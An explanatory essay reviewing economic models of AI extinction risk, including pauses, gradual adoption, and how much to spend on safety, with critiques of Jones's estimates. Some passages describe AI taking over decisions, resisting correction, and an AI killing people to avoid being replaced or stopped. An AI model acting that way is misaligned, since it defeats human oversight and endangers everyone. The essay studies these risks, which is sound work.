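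Jones then tried a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30% a year. The pause raised total well-being by up to 3.27% when γ was low and the planner was patient, but in most cases the lost growth outweighed the added safety. When the planner could choose the length of the pause, the best length was often zero. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind this last result. The program had settled on pause lengths that were better only than nearby ones, and the corrected version finds that pausing is worthwhile in cases where Jones's table shows no pause. Jones's original conclusion, that a pause requires a low γ or a patient planner, is therefore unreliable. The correction fits the logic of the model, since people near the ceiling lose little by waiting to get richer.

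A pause can also help by revealing how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. In their example, the initial probability that the technology is harmful is 20%, and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the probability that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%.

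The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption only when the potential damage is large. A more capable technology then does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm.

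Jones's paper came out in December 2024, three months after Acemoglu and Lensman's in the same journal, but the two models are hard to combine. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster destroys output but leaves a society that can still change course. Their planner is also indifferent to risk, so the curvature of utility that drives Jones's results is absent from their model.

In their model, knowledge also arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms show up only in use, so society learns nothing by waiting. Take an AI that brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, it is worth using only if the probability of harm is below 25%. But if one period of full use reveals whether the AI is harmful, society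 can then drop a harmful one and keep a safe one. If the next period counts 90% as much as the present one, the trial is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below 39%.

Gans's argument is strongest when adoption is reversible, and it concerns harms such as misinformation and job losses. It does not apply to extinction, because no one would survive to learn from it. Smaller accidents might still warn of a larger one, so some use of AI could be informative even in Jones's setting.

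### Extinction that comes later

In both of Jones's models, the danger is over once the choice is made. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider AI that takes over economic and political decisions and causes extinction at various times. The AI may have harmful goals from the start, it may begin with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, or the side effects of rapid growth may build up until they become lethal. If there is a 50% chance each that AI arrives, takes over, has bad goals and resists correction, the probability of extinction is 1/8 from bad goals plus 1/16 from later resistance to correction, or about 19% in total.

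In an April 2026 revision, they calculate what risks a planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1.5. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, and would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. These limits are closely related because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the total weight. If the danger builds up with consumption, it must never exceed about 1 in 11,000 a year.

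These limits are far stricter than Jones's, mostly because of how Growiec and Prettner set the value of life. They set well-being to zero at a minimum level of consumption, rather than matching the value of life to what people pay for safety. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at the US average, compared with Jones's $250,000. Using Jones's value of 6 years of consumption in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%.

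## Jones's 2025 estimate of what to spend on reducing the risk, and the replies

In Jones's 2023 model, society could either use AI or stop it. In 2025 he assumed that companies would build it anyway and asked how much to spend on making it safer. Jones says he first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics, but Covid-19 changed his mind. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to avoid it. If AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, similar spending might be worthwhile.

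The comparison is based on what people did, and Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the best amount. In 2020 he and two co-authors calculated that society would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

Jones therefore relies mainly on the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per person. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only some of it.

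### How the model works

In the model, a person has a fixed income for a period of ten years, spends an amount x on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). Otherwise people live out their lives. The risk depends on spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no amount of spending gets the risk below 0.5%. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

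The person should keep spending until the consumption given up with the last dollar is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious numbers. He takes η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180, which is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000. The product is 1.8%, so the person should spend almost 2% of income.

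The full model gives a much higher answer, because spending is more effective in it. Ten years from now, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers v from 180 to 135, and discounting brings it to about 122. With γ (the curvature of utility) equal to 2, the best share solves

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 is α, and 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5% × 122. Both sides of the equation are about 3 when s = 15.8%. The person spends 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

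| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
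| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share is lower when spending is very effective, because less money is needed. In the last row, Jones adds one future population as large as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples what is at stake.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2% and a removable share of that risk between 0% and 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

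The simulations show how the spending estimate varies across the ranges of values Jones chose, but they contain no data on the risk or on the effect of spending. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked how much risk reduction the model assumes per dollar. The commenter said they would be very concerned if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

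### When to spend nothing

Spending nothing is right when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones expresses this as

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and people should spend a lot. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and they should spend nothing.

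The factor T appears to be an error. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes about ten times as much risk as spending it for one year, but also costs ten times as much, so the number of years should cancel. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods, which understates the cost of safety by a factor of ten. Without T, the left side is 0.3 in the baseline, and the best amount to spend is zero.

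A calculation in dollars leads to the same conclusion. With GDP per person at $85,000 a year, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million.

With consistent units and everything else as in the baseline, spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can still arrive at his large spending estimates. But the risks in his simulations average 1%, and with consistent units the best amount to spend would be zero in most of the runs.

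Jones has since told Gilson (2026), a writer at Stanford's business school, that a 1% risk is enough to justify economically large action. With consistent units, that holds only if safety spending is more effective than in his baseline.

In slides for a September 2025 conference, Jones ended with a more modest figure of $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, which he called straightforward to justify. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $100 billion once pays off if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points. Under his baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points. But Jones chose that assumption by imagining a whole year's GDP spent on reducing the risk, and the first billions in a small field could achieve far more per dollar.

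### What people spend now

Jones's baseline gives no weight to the trillions of people who might live in the future, although arguments for spending heavily to prevent extinction often rely on them. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley had already argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, can justify large spending. They write about catastrophes in general, while Jones tries to find the best amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI.

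Current spending is far lower. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a November 2025 *New York Times* article, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent just over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. His method, set out in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, is mainly to add up grants from a few large funders.

A more recent count is much higher. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, more than half of it from one organization, Coefficient Giving. The bulletin counts some money twice and leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. Including the companies may not change the total much, since Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, describes their investment in safety staff as a rounding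 error compared with what they spend on making systems more powerful. Jones's modest $100 billion is still more than 50 times the 2026 total.

### What asteroid defense implies about the value of a life

*Existential AI risk* (Judith Chevalier, 2025) accepts that society should invest much more in reducing the risk, but doubts that the response to Covid-19 or the usual value of a life predicts what society will pay. A person who stays home in a pandemic mostly protects themselves, and a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Protection against extinction, however, covers everyone, including those who paid nothing. Chevalier instead looks at asteroids, which also threaten everyone.

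Each year there is roughly a 1-in-700,000 chance of an asteroid impact that could end civilization and a 1-in-20,000 chance of one that could destroy a city. The United States covers about 2% of the earth's surface, so Chevalier puts the yearly risk to the country at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's program, which changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022, has cut the risk in half. Over ten years that removes a risk of 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. The program cost at most $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million after allowing for the ten years that pass before the danger arrives.

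Her calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one city as if it killed the whole US population. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still less than a fifth of the benchmark. The comparison also depends on her assumption that further spending would save lives at the same cost. Someone who buys only one $20 smoke alarm may still value their life highly, because a second alarm would add almost no protection. If NASA has already taken the cheapest measures, the $0.75 million figure shows that the program was a bargain but is weak evidence of the most that Americans would pay.

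Chevalier considers two explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, and some philosophers doubt that it is bad at all. Or people may care a lot about extinction but misjudge small probabilities, so politicians feel little pressure to act. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of Americans said asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA and 9% opposed it. That fits the second explanation better, although the survey did not ask what people would pay. In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to find most of the large asteroids near the earth, but then left the work largely unfunded for years.

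Jones's method adds up individual deaths, so it cannot show whether extinction is worse than the sum of those deaths. In a variation that includes future people, he treats extinction as worse, so his estimate of what to spend nearly doubles.

Free-riding makes the problem harder. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. This suggests that worldwide spending will fall far short of what worldwide lives would justify, though it doesn't explain the $0.75 million, which counts only American lives. With AI, countries have a further incentive to free-ride, because a country that slows down gives up profits and others may respond by speeding up. Jones sees the same problem among companies, and described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab expects the race to go on without it and decides that it would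 be safer in the lead. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, though he thinks AI may be harder to contain.

### Other doubts about the estimate

Lashkari also questioned the 2025 paper's comparison of AI with Covid-19. Covid-19 killed identifiable people and the cost of avoiding it was fairly clear, he argues, whereas both the danger from AI and the remedy are more speculative. He suggests climate change as another parallel and puts US spending on it at 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP. That is close to Jones's minimum of 1% for AI, although climate trends are easier to predict.

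He is also wary of the expert survey, because people tend to overstate small probabilities and their answers depend on how a question is framed. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, who objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Jones's choice of a 1% baseline, well below the survey's medians, was a reasonable answer to these concerns. The units problem weakens that answer, because large spending is now justified only if the risk is closer to the survey's figures.

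Lashkari also asks whether a planner should average over probabilities that nobody knows. A planner averse to ambiguity instead chooses the option that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. If only the size of the risk is unclear, the planner assumes a high risk and spends more. If the effectiveness of spending is also unclear, the worst case may be that spending achieves nothing, in which case the planner spends nothing.

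Lashkari's most practical objection is that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development. In the model, income is the same however much people spend on safety. Yet most of the safety proposals Lashkari reviewed would also affect development, and a measure that delays useful AI costs more than the money spent on it. Jones mentions slowing AI development and focusing on narrow uses such as medical research as possible strategies, but does not model them.

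Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models both choices. An AI lab divides its computing power among improving its models, safety research and serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research does not change the pace of development, but moving it from model improvement slows development and gives safety research more time. In the baseline, doing safety research early with computing power taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also slows development lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. A lab in this model can therefore get most of the reduction in risk without slowing development, but the model assumes that safety research works well.

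Joshua Gans, who attended the September conference, questioned one of the reasons for expecting a catastrophe, which he describes as the fear that a superintelligent AI would kill people because they threaten its existence. He argues that people are not slowing AI down, because it is too valuable to them. As long as AI stays valuable, people have no reason to threaten it, so it has no need to kill them.

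This argument addresses only the fear of an AI that acts in self-defense. An AI might also harm people because they are in the way of some other goal, or because someone tells it to. Gans accepts that malicious use is a serious risk and wants people to pay more attention to it. The argument is also incomplete on self-defense, because people regularly replace valuable software with something better, so even a very useful AI that wanted to keep running would have to worry about being replaced.

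### A place in the research program

Economists who study advanced AI recognize the risk of catastrophe but write little about it. At its September 2025 conference at Stanford, NBER asked participants to assume that transformative AI exists and work out the consequences for their own fields. Of the sixteen studies in the resulting volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, only Jones's is mainly about extinction. It appears last, with a comment by Chevalier.

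The editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, repeat the baseline estimate of around 16% of GDP in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. They say that dangers described in other chapters, such as a collapse in the supply of reliable information and the concentration of economic power, make the analysis more credible. Those dangers are serious, but they provide little evidence about the probability that AI kills everyone.

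In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), the same three economists, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, name safety risks as one of nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, alongside growth, innovation and income distribution. Few economists seem to have taken up this challenge. By June 2026 the index EconPapers listed two citations of Jones's chapter. In a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek divided the subject into growth, labor markets, and risks and alignment, and said he unfortunately did not have very much to say about the last. In July 2026 he, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Tom Cunningham organized a public statement whose signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes it as a call to prepare urgently for AI's economic impacts.
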